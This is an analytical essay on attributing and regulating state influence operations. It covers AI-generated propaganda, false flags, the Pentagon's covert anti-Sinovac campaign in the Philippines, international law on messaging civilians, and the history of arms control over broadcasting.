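The choice of model reveals little about who ran an operation, because operators everywhere use the same commercial products. The Russian flag-raising videos that ISW traced came from an American and a Chinese video model. EEAS (2026), a report by the EU's diplomatic service, found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, up from 41 the year before. It also describes texts that follow nearly identical templates in several languages. A shared template may connect posts from one operation, but two unrelated operators could also produce it by giving the same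 model similar instructions.

AI also creates new evidence, because a model provider may hold an operator's instructions, payment details and times of use. One ChatGPT user tried to draft a status report that described the Chinese teams behind a campaign, which gave OpenAI information that the teams' public posts would not have contained. These records can show what an operator was trying to do, and they are harder to imitate than a writing style.

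AI providers, like social media platforms, usually publish their conclusions without the underlying records, and they have no records for open models that operators run themselves. A careful operator could also leave false clues by writing instructions to the model in another country's language.

### False flags and mistaken labels

In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. Within about two months, investigators were looking at a Russian hacking group instead, and in 2018 Britain publicly listed CyberCaliphate among the names used by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The hackers had faked the most obvious clues, the name and the slogans, but not the technical traces of the break-in.

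Attackers can also leave false technical traces. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put features of a North Korean group's code into their own. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that part of this evidence was forged, and American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the attack.

Domestic groups can also pose as foreign ones. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that a small group of Democratic activists had imitated Russian methods during Alabama's 2017 Senate election. Their internal report described a "false flag" meant to suggest that Russian bots supported the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Jonathon Morgan, a leading participant, said he did not recall the Russian ruse. If the internal report was accurate, journalists who wrote about Moore's Russian followers unknowingly helped the activists' operation.

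Ordinary citizens can be wrongly linked to a foreign operation without anyone intending it. In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, launched Hamilton 68, a website that followed about 600 Twitter accounts it linked to Russian influence. News organisations often cited it as a measure of what "Russian bots" were saying. Internal emails published in 2023 showed that Twitter's staff had reconstructed the list and found mostly ordinary American, Canadian and British users. The alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled every account and that journalists had misread the site. The site's small print supported that reply, but readers could not check the accounts themselves because the alliance had not disclosed the list.

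Smith and colleagues run a similar risk in their main worked example, which starts from more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine, collected between July and December 2023. Analysts judged 86 clusters of related messages to be pro-Kremlin, based on the stories told and the channels that shared them. One story was that elites profit while ordinary soldiers suffer. Many patriotic Ukrainians could believe that, since corruption was among the public's main worries.

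Smith and colleagues have evidence of organised Russian activity, including posting instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia and 223 accounts identified as bots. They also acknowledge that some people spread the material unwittingly. The messages match Russian propaganda, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts used that match to select them. The evidence for a Russian campaign is fairly good, but it does not show that everyone who repeated the campaign's claims was part of it.

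### The pro-Western network of 2022

Investigators may also overlook a sponsor because they are focused on others. The reports in Pamment and Smith's review blamed Russia most often, in 49% of cases, followed by Iran, in 12%. In July and August 2022, however, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping groups of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, called their activity the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that open-source researchers had yet analysed.

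The accounts used fake personas with computer-generated faces and posed as independent news outlets, much as Russian and Iranian operations had, so these methods could not identify the sponsor. The timing of the posts was clearer evidence of coordination. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost entirely in the first second of a minute, which suggests they used scheduling software.

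The clues to location were less consistent. Facebook's public data listed the administrators of four pages as being in France, although Meta traced the network to the United States. The accounts were busiest between 12:00 and 18:00 GMT, which includes much of the working day on the American east coast but is also late afternoon and evening in Iran and Afghanistan, when many of the intended readers would have been online.

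Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin". Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had not seen the platforms' technical evidence, did not name an organisation. In November, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) went further and reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". This wording ties some of the people involved to the military but doesn't show whether a commander had approved the work.

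The Pentagon launched a review of its psychological operations after the fake accounts were discovered, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2022). The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, tied some of the accounts to the Pentagon. A Pentagon spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review but neither confirmed nor denied that the military had run the accounts, and he warned against assuming that the Defense Department was responsible. The public evidence that the accounts formed a single network was strong, and the evidence of a military connection was fairly good, but the public did not learn who had ordered the operation.

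The operation seems to have achieved little. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their connection to the US military.

### What Britain released after the Salisbury poisoning

Governments can sometimes add evidence that platforms and researchers lack. On 12 March 2018 Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible for poisoning Sergei and Yulia Skripal. She left open whether the Russian state had ordered the attack or lost control of its nerve agent. Two days later, after Russia offered no credible explanation, she held the state responsible.

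Britain's accusation over the Skripal poisoning narrowed from Russia to the GRU and then to two people. In April Britain published intelligence that Russia had studied how to deliver nerve agents on door handles, and that GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email. In September it named two suspects, said they were GRU officers travelling under false names, and released their photographs.

Outsiders could also check the details. Investigators at Bellingcat and The Insider used the published names and photographs to search Russian records, and identified the suspects as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin. The two men had told RT that they were tourists visiting Salisbury's cathedral.

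In their Small Wars Journal essay, Krewson and Clarke credit the allied expulsions to the public release of intelligence identifying the GRU. The order of events does not fully support this. Most of the expulsions came in late March, before Britain published its intelligence in April and months before it named the suspects. Allied governments probably acted on private briefings, the nerve agent itself and their existing distrust of Moscow. The later releases strengthened the public case more than they helped create the coalition.

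Salisbury is also an unusually favourable example, because a poisoning leaves chemical samples and camera footage. Released intelligence can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments published intelligence about chemical and biological weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Disclosure helps most when others can test it against evidence the government does not control.

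### When is a state responsible for its contractors?

Legal attribution is a separate question from identifying the operator. Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) argues that practice falls short of the rules partly because the law of attribution has been neglected.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as a military intelligence service, even if officers acting in their official role exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible by accepting a group's conduct as its own.

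Courts have set a high standard for control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses because there was no proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in 2007.

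If a Kremlin official tells a contractor to publish a particular false story, that instruction should be enough to attribute the publication to Russia. A yearly grant to a company that chooses its own stories probably would not be enough. The link is weaker still for a blogger whom Russian state media often quote. Even when an operation is clearly linked to a state, the state has broken international law only if the operation also violates one of its international obligations.

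Policymakers often use a looser scale. The American cyber expert Jason Healey proposed ten levels of state responsibility for cyberattacks. At the lowest, the state forbids an attack and helps to stop it, and at the highest, it carries out the attack with its own staff. Smith and colleagues adapt the scale to influence operations and place the Ukrainian corruption campaign between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". Outsiders control a state-shaped operation with some help from the state, while in a state-coordinated one the state coordinates and supports them, often secretly.

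Neither level would clearly pass the test of effective control. Smith and colleagues had no payment records or contracts, and they acknowledge that open sources did not prove direct command. Their finding could justify a diplomatic protest, but holding Russia legally responsible for the contractors' acts would require more evidence.

### What "high confidence" means

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the American intelligence agencies' three levels of confidence. "High" generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement, but such a judgement "still carries a risk of being wrong". The levels describe the evidence and do not correspond to fixed probabilities. Britain's official yardstick instead ties words to ranges of probability, so "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

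Smith and colleagues compare several confidence scales, but do so inconsistently. Their comparison counts 60% to 79% as high confidence, while their Ukrainian example uses the term only for 80% or more. They also give Microsoft's scale five levels with percentages, although Microsoft's own paper has three levels and no percentages.

The differences matter for the 73% in the example with states A and B.

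| Scale | What it grades | Label for a 73% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, following US intelligence | Quality of the evidence | No fixed label |
| British government yardstick | Probability | "Likely" or "probable" |
| Smith and colleagues, comparison of scales | Probability | High confidence |
| Smith and colleagues, Ukrainian example | Probability | Below high confidence |
| EEAS, categories of channel | Connection to a state | No equivalent |

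The EU's diplomatic service classifies channels as official, state-controlled, state-linked or state-aligned. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in its 2025 data, 86% were state-aligned, meaning the service had not attributed them to anyone. It attributed 29% of the year's 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. It reports signs that the unattributed incidents were coordinated with known Russian or Chinese networks. These signs are a reason to investigate the incidents, but they don't establish that all 540 were Russian or Chinese attacks.

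A single confidence level also hides which of the four judgements is weak. In late 2022, an honest public statement about the pro-Western network might have expressed high confidence that the accounts belonged together, moderate confidence that people connected to the US military ran them, and no firm view on who gave the order.

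## When are civilians the target, and what does the law forbid?

Influence operations are often aimed at civilians, and international law does not forbid this in itself. A force at war may try to mislead civilians or win them over, but it may not encourage war crimes or threaten violence mainly to terrorise civilians. The law is less clear in peacetime. Lawyers disagree about when a lie becomes coercion and whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad.

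NATO, Russian and Chinese military doctrine texts all describe civilians as possible targets of influence. Planners expect changes in public opinion to affect political and military decision-makers. Online messages also spread beyond their intended audience, so a Tagalog post written for readers in Manila may reach a nurse in California.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines

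In spring 2020 the US military began a covert campaign to make Filipinos distrust medical aid from China. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) carries the Reuters investigation that exposed it. American officers feared that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines would draw the Philippines away from Washington. In one speech, President Rodrigo Duterte had asked China for early access to a vaccine and promised to stop challenging its expansion in the South China Sea. Chinese officials had also suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan. A senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

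Soldiers and contractors at a psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, ran accounts that posed as Filipinos. Reuters identified at least 300 matching accounts on X, almost all created in summer 2020. They used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus" and called Chinese masks and vaccines fake. US Central Command ran its own version for Muslims in the Middle East and Central Asia, claiming that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, the main Chinese manufacturer involved, denied this, and many Islamic authorities said that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible anyway.

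General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, had pressed Washington for the campaign. In 2019, Defence Secretary Mark Esper had already issued a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which removed the diplomats' veto. Congress had also authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones that year.

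Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that its staff had easily spotted the fake accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading COVID-related propaganda, but the campaign continued. Facebook then complained to the new Biden administration, whose National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021. Some deceptive posts about COVID still appeared that summer.

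The Pentagon's public account has changed since Reuters exposed the campaign. It defended the decision on 14 June 2024, the day the Reuters report came out, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). By 25 June it had told Manila that it had "made some missteps" and that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy, as Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports. In July a spokesman said an initial review had found that the US military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters cited, but he would not say whether contractors had run the accounts that published them.

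The Pentagon has withdrawn parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the new policy restricts messages aimed at broad populations. An internal audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing influence services.

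Philippine Senator Imee Marcos called for an inquiry in *PSR No. 1052 filed by Sen. Imee Marcos to conduct an inquiry* (Senate of the Philippines, 2024). At a hearing on 25 June, she asked whether the campaign had broken international law and whether the Philippines had any legal recourse.

### Did the campaign cost lives?

Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any of them refused a vaccine as a result. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that the effect was impossible to measure.

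In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. The low vaccination rate is weak evidence that the campaign discouraged people, because the first Sinovac doses had arrived only in March. *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* found that the country was still struggling with access and distribution, and that hesitancy was not yet the main barrier.

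Many Filipinos also had an earlier reason for doubt. In 2017 the drug company Sanofi disclosed that its dengue vaccine, which many schoolchildren had received, could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* describes how general vaccination rates then plummeted, which helped measles and polio return. Confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020, when the American campaign began.

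A campaign can cause deaths that are too few to detect in national figures. Suppose 50,000 people followed the accounts, and the posts kept 1% of them (500 people) from getting vaccinated. If vaccination would have cut each person's risk of dying from COVID-19 by half a percentage point, two or three of them would have died because of the campaign. Researchers could not pick those deaths out of the almost 67,000 that the Philippines had recorded by 2024. The 1% and the half point are invented, but the accounts did have tens of thousands of followers.

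Exposing a covert operation can also do harm. The CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. When Pakistanis found out, some turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers.

### What may a force tell civilians in war?

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies only to armed conflicts and conduct connected with them. The United States was not at war with China or the Philippines in 2020, so this law did not cover the vaccine campaign. It would cover many of the messages that armed forces plan to send during a war over Taiwan or in eastern Europe.

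The ban on attacking civilians covers very few messages, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Many lawyers also consider an act's consequences, and would count a false signal that makes two trains collide as an attack. Spreading a rumour that makes residents distrust their mayor is not an attack. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accept in *Foghorns of war* (2023) that a force may try to influence civilians and even incite them to oppose a party to the conflict.

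Other rules do apply to messages, including the ban on acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Rodenhäuser and D’Cunha give the example of hacking a network to broadcast false air-raid alarms, which could be unlawful if the aim is to keep residents in terror or drive them out. The word "primary" matters because a commander can often claim another purpose. The best-known conviction for terrorising civilians is that of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It concerned the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, so it gives courts limited guidance on messages alone.

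A force also may not encourage war crimes. In the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done so by giving the Contra rebels a manual on psychological operations that advised "neutralising" selected judges and officials. The same principle forbids a post urging people to kill prisoners. A threat to take no prisoners is unlawful even if the force sends it only to enemy soldiers.

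Perfidy means gaining an enemy's trust by falsely invoking the protection of the law of war, intending to betray that trust. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by waving a white flag to draw an opponent into the open and then shooting. Ordinary deception, such as a false report about where an army will attack, is a lawful ruse. The perfidy rule protects the enemy's forces, so it gives little protection to civilians who believe a false online post.

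The duty of constant care could cover much more. The 1977 protocol requires a force to take constant care to spare civilians in its "military operations", a broader term than attacks. The ICRC's *Protection of civilians against digital threats* applies the duty to "cyber and other digital operations" and calls on the parties to a war to assess and prevent the harm they may cause. An officer planning a false report about a hospital would then have to consider who might stop going there. But whether every influence campaign counts as a military operation is disputed. The United States also never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

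### Harmful information can be lawful, or true

The ICRC's *Harmful information* defines harmful information as any information that can cause or trigger harm to people affected by armed conflict. This includes honest mistakes and true information spread with malicious intent. The ICRC is concerned with the effects of such information. For example, a false alert can send people towards danger, and a misleading report about a missing person can make a family's search harder.

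This is a useful test for aid workers, but it is not a legal test. A truthful report that a clinic has run out of medicine may cause panic without breaking any rule. The wider Red Cross movement plans to train its staff to detect and answer harmful information, and *Building the Movement's Strategic and Operational Preparedness to Address Harmful Information* (ICRC, IFRC and Swiss Red Cross, 2026) explains that the plan is not meant to create legal obligations.

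Governments have moved some way towards the ICRC's legal position. *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024), a resolution that states and Red Cross bodies adopted at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, reaffirms that the bans on terror and incitement help protect civilians from digital activities. It also calls for more study of how and when the law's basic principles apply, and notes that states hold diverse views.

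### When does a lie become coercion?

In peacetime, the main rule between states is non-intervention. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state breaks it by using coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Public health policy is plainly such a matter, so the vaccine campaign's legality under this rule depends on whether it was coercive.

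On a narrow view, coercion means forcing a government into a decision, for example by threatening to cut off its fuel unless it changes a policy. The American posts did not do this, since Manila remained free to buy and offer Sinovac. On a broader view, an operation is coercive if it takes control of a matter away from the state. In 2022 Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, gave the example of cyber operations that prevent essential medical services from being provided. A campaign that emptied vaccination centres might meet this test, but there is no evidence that the American one did.

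Some governments, including France's, hold that violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful even without coercion. Britain denies that such a separate rule exists for cyber operations. The Philippines would therefore have an easier case on France's view than on Britain's. *The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hathaway et al., 2021) discusses vaccine disinformation under both sovereignty and non-intervention, and calls sovereignty a "(non-)rule".

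The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, directly protects people's rights to hold opinions without interference and to seek and receive information, and it forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. The United States, Russia and the Philippines have ratified it, while China has signed but not ratified it. The rights in the covenant still apply in wartime, although a government can restrict some of them in an emergency. ARTICLE 19's *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) proposes a framework for free expression in armed conflict, partly because technology companies have become important actors in wars.

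The covenant may not protect people abroad. It obliges a state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads this as excluding them. The UN committee that monitors the treaty disagrees, holding that a state's duty to respect life can extend to people elsewhere if the state's activities affect them directly and foreseeably. On the committee's view, a Filipino whom the posts had persuaded to refuse a vaccine might have a claim, but would still have to prove that the posts caused the refusal.

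The covenant also requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war". The UN committee limits this to propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression or another breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter, so it does not cover all military persuasion. The ban would cover a broadcast urging an unprovoked invasion but not a campaign against a vaccine. The United States and Britain entered reservations to protect free speech.

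### Four invented messages

The table applies these rules to four messages from a military command.

| Message | In armed conflict | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| A false evacuation route, sent to civilians | Unlawful if it steers them into danger or uses them as a shield | Could violate the right to life; possibly intervention |
| A fake surrender order, sent to enemy soldiers | Usually a lawful ruse | Probably intervention |
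| A true report of heavy losses | Lawful, unless it exposes prisoners | Lawful |
| A personal message built on stolen health data | No clear general ban | Violates privacy, if the state's duties reach the person |

Suppose a force impersonates a town's mayor and announces that the eastern road is safe. If the force knows the road is mined and wants residents to use it, many lawyers would call the message an attack on civilians. If it wants the crowd to block enemy tanks, it breaks the rule against moving civilians to shield military operations. But if the road is safe and the force only wants the western road clear for its own convoy, impersonating the mayor may be lawful. Residents who discover the deception may still ignore the next warning, even if it is real.

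*Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* proposes a new rule against disinformation that threatens civilians' survival, excluding operations that cause only inconvenience, irritation or stress. The rule would clearly cover the mined road but not the harmless detour. False claims about a vaccine would be harder to classify, because they slightly raise the risk of death for many people.

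The fake surrender order has a precedent in a March 2022 deepfake that showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to lay down their arms. Deceiving soldiers about their own leader's orders is a ruse, because it does not abuse the law's protection. It would become part of an act of perfidy if the sender promised safety to anyone who came out under a white flag while planning to shoot them. Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime in any case. In peacetime, a forged order that made another country's army stand down would take control of that army away from its government, so it would meet the broader test of coercion much more easily than the vaccine posts do.

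A force may lawfully publish an accurate list of a brigade's dead and wounded, even if it aims to break the brigade's morale. But if it adds photographs of identifiable prisoners, it will usually break the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners from "insults and public curiosity". The rule protects the prisoners' dignity and their families' safety, so it applies even if the photographs are accurate.

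For the last message, suppose hackers copy a clinic's records and software then sends a message to an engineer at a power station. It mentions the engineer's treatment for depression and suggests that staying at work will make it worse. The law of war has no general rule on privacy and allows a force to collect information about its enemy. But it gives medical services special protection, so the theft may be unlawful if it disrupts the clinic. The ICRC wants clearer protection for civilian data. It raised the subject at a UN meeting in July 2026, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

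In peacetime, both the theft and the message interfere with the engineer's privacy, whether or not the message works. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain was answerable for intercepting communications on its own territory, although the two applicants lived abroad. A European state that searched stolen records on its own computers might be answerable for the same reason, even if the engineer lived abroad. The ruling does not bind the United States or China, which never joined the European Convention, or Russia, which left it in 2022.

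### Is anyone using stolen data this way?

The personal data needed to target civilians exists. In Small Wars Journal, Robert Green attributes breaches at the health insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the US government's personnel office to Chinese state hackers. He also describes declassified White House material about a catalogue, held by a Chinese hacking group around 2019, that listed American voter rolls, biometric data, and medical records with Social Security numbers. Green worries most about children's data, because a 14-year-old with a profile may one day become an intelligence analyst.

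Green calls this data "ammunition" but gives no example of a message that anyone built from it. Foreign spies have other uses for such records, including identifying American officers or finding people with debts. Experiments also suggest that tailoring an argument to a person does little to make it more persuasive. But a stranger who knows someone's diagnosis can frighten that person without winning an argument. In 2017 the Associated Press reported that Ukrainian soldiers near the front were receiving threatening text messages. The senders targeted phones in the area, which required only the phones' location.

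### Rules about a force's own citizens

American law bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it. Pentagon policy also forbids psychological operations against American audiences. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 governs the State Department and government broadcasters such as Voice of America, not the Defense Department, though many people attribute these limits to it. Congress relaxed the act in 2013 so that Americans could obtain those broadcasters' programmes more easily.

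The military rules depend on whom a message targets. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans, and Special Operations Command told Biddle that its online operations do not target them. But more than a million people in the United States speak Tagalog at home, and any of them can read a public post on X. A command can honestly deny targeting them while knowing that some will see the post. The rules also do not protect Filipinos, although their country is a treaty ally.

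A force can also monitor its own citizens without sending them anything, which raises a separate problem. In January 2023 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch published a former soldier's account of the army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information operations. The soldier said the unit had collected British people's posts about the government's handling of the pandemic. If a profile did not state a real name and nationality, the unit reportedly assumed its owner might be a foreign agent. The government replied that the work used public posts to study disinformation trends and did not target individuals.

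Both versions could be partly true. Software that looks for trends has to collect individual posts, and an analyst has to look at the accounts behind a trend to tell whether it is foreign. Treating unidentified users as possibly foreign makes a ban on domestic monitoring almost meaningless, since many people post under a nickname. Even public posts may be protected, because the European Court of Human Rights has held since 2000 that public information can fall within private life if the authorities systematically collect and store it.

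A stricter rule could require a civilian body to approve any military study of domestic debate, and require the unit to delete posts once it has counted them. A government could still ask the army for help in an emergency, but there would be a record that parliament could check.

### Does the mind need a right of its own?

Some lawyers think existing rules do not address the main wrong in manipulation, which is interference with how a person thinks. In 2014 the German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a human right to mental self-determination. They distinguish direct interventions, such as slipping someone a drug, from indirect ones that reach the mind through the senses, and are much more willing to permit the latter. A fake post is indirect, so the right they propose would prohibit it only if lawyers could agree on what separates manipulation from ordinary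 persuasion.

The usual objection is that the law already protects the mind. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference, and allows no restrictions on either. In 2022 Bublitz himself criticised a newer set of proposed "neurorights", warning of rights inflation and arguing for developing existing rights.

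The objection is fairly strong for military influence. A Filipino deceived by an account run from Tampa already has a right to form opinions freely, but would struggle to show that the United States must respect that right abroad and that the posts changed a decision. A new right would face the same two problems. It might still help if it defined manipulation narrowly, for example as exploiting a person's illness while hiding who is speaking. A broad definition would be dangerous, because a government that already describes foreign news as an attack on its citizens' minds could cite the new right to justify blocking that news.

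## Could arms control limit these operations?

Arms control might limit a few especially dangerous acts, such as forging a nuclear order or tampering with a missile warning system. Existing agreements on military AI barely cover persuasion, and a general ban on influence operations is very unlikely because governments disagree about what it should forbid and could rarely prove a violation. Hotlines are more promising because two governments can use one to deal with a suspected fake without first agreeing on who made it.

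### What arms control usually needs

Arms control usually works only if both sides can define what they are limiting, check whether the other complies, gain something from the limit, and penalize a breach. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, met these conditions for most of the time it was in force. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could visit missile bases to check the declared numbers. Each government wanted a cap on the other's missiles, and either could have built more if the other cheated. Even so, inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

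Influence operations are much harder to define than missiles. Missiles have few civilian uses, but language models, social media accounts and the ability to write in Tagalog have many, so a treaty could not sensibly ban the tools. It could ban a kind of content, such as propaganda that destabilises a country, but governments would then decide which criticism counts as destabilising. A ban on a method, such as posing as another country's citizens, would be easier to define and less dangerous to free speech, though it would not cover state television.

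Inspection would achieve little. An inspector at an influence contractor's office would see ordinary computer work, and the contractor could move the accounts to another company the same day. Platforms hold better evidence, but they are private companies, and an operator can run an open model without any provider seeing how it is used.

The rivals have little shared interest in arms control because they want to ban different things. Russia and China mainly want to keep hostile content away from their own citizens, while Western governments mainly want to stop covert methods, including fake accounts and the leaking of stolen emails. Each side would have to give up something it values to get what it wants.

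A simple calculation shows why breaches are also cheap. Suppose breaking an agreement is worth *g* to a state, others catch and correctly blame it with probability *p*, and the penalty costs *c*. A state that complies may still be falsely blamed, with probability *f*. Cheating is then worth *g* − *pc* on average, and complying is worth −*fc*. The state does better by complying only if

(*p* − *f*) × *c* > *g*

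| Case | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of blaming a state that complied | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra missiles at a known base | 90% | 0% | More than 1.1 times the gain |
| Covert campaign, good evidence | 30% | 10% | More than 5 times the gain |
| Covert campaign, poor evidence | 20% | 15% | More than 20 times the gain |

The percentages are invented, but they show that false accusations weaken a treaty as well as being unfair. A state that expects to be blamed whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. Large penalties are also hard to arrange. More than two dozen governments expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, but few would do so over a network of fake accounts.

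### The broadcasting convention of 1936

Governments have tried a general agreement before. In September 1936, when radio had made it easy to address another country's population directly, 28 governments met in Geneva and negotiated the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, which the League of Nations published in 1937. Parties promised to stop broadcasts that incited people to disturb the internal order of another party's territory, and to keep their stations from inciting war. They also had to stop false statements likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or should have known, that the statements were false.

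Two other duties would still be useful today. Stations had to correct harmful false statements as soon as possible, even if the error was discovered only after the broadcast. Governments had to ensure, "especially in time of crisis", that news about international relations was verified before it aired. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, the parties were to take it to arbitration or a court.

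Radio was a fairly easy case for arms control. Anyone with a receiver could hear a breach, and engineers could usually locate a powerful transmitter. The convention failed mainly because the states that mattered most did not want it. Italy withdrew its delegation during the final days and Hungary refused to sign, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). Germany, Japan and the United States were not among the 28 signatories. The Soviet Union signed, but declared in a statement published by the League of Nations that the convention should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. In May 1938, a month after the convention came into force, a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had still not ratified it (Hansard, *Broadcasting (International Convention)*).

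According to the UN Treaty Collection, the Soviet Union ratified the convention in February 1983. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed within about two and a half years. In the same decade, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left. France explained that the convention did not seem compatible with its 1982 broadcasting law, which had ended the state's monopoly. The convention had required governments to include its rules in private stations' operating terms, which fitted badly with independent broadcasting.

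These opposite movements suggest that the treaty had come to suit governments that feared foreign radio better than governments that sponsored it. The Soviet Union also refused compulsory arbitration and kept the right to take any measures to protect its interests. Russia is still a party, as are Finland and Norway, so in theory it has promised both countries that it will stop Russian stations from broadcasting harmful statements that the stations know to be false. There is no sign that this promise has restrained Russian state television.

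### Russia's proposals and the censorship objection

In 1998 Russia proposed a UN resolution on information technology and international security, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. It asked governments for their views on the threats and on possible international principles, but banned nothing. Russia proposed a similar text every year after that. The United States suspected that the resolutions were a route to a treaty that would limit its own technology and legitimise censorship, and in 2005 it cast the only vote against. It changed its approach under President Obama and co-sponsored the resolution in 2010.

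Russia got a binding agreement among friendlier governments in June 2009, when the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, then Russia, China and four Central Asian states, signed one on international information security. Its list of threats includes spreading information harmful to other states' political and social systems or to their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. Its definition of information war, which is almost the same as the one Russia's Defence Ministry used two years later, includes mass psychological influence on a population. The agreement therefore plainly covers influence operations. However, it doesn't require the harmful information to be false, and the governments that signed it already broadly agreed on controlling what their citizens read.

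In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct to all UN members. States would cooperate to curb information that incited terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that undermined another country's stability or its spiritual and cultural environment. A revised code in January 2015, also sponsored by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, dropped the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment from that pledge and recognised that people have the same rights online as offline. It kept the promises to curb material that incites separatism or extremism and not to use information technology to undermine other states' stability.

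Western governments objected that such rules would license censorship. If a Finnish station published an accurate Russian-language report on Russian casualties in Ukraine, Russian officials could say that it undermines stability and, under the 2011 code, ask Finland to help suppress it. The objection is strong because both codes apply to information based on its effect, and true reports can be very destabilising for a government that has lied.

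Refusing the codes also left Western forces free to run covert operations, such as the American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. The European Union banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, so governments that reject an international rule on content may still restrict foreign state media at home. But neither point makes the codes safer. Western governments would show that they had been serious about the principle only if they offered a rule against covert methods that also bound their own armed forces.

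### The UN talks up to December 2026

UN negotiators have mostly avoided the question by concentrating on computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, such as protecting critical infrastructure and helping states under cyberattack, but none forbids covert persuasion. The working group that followed disagreed about whether its mandate covered disinformation, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

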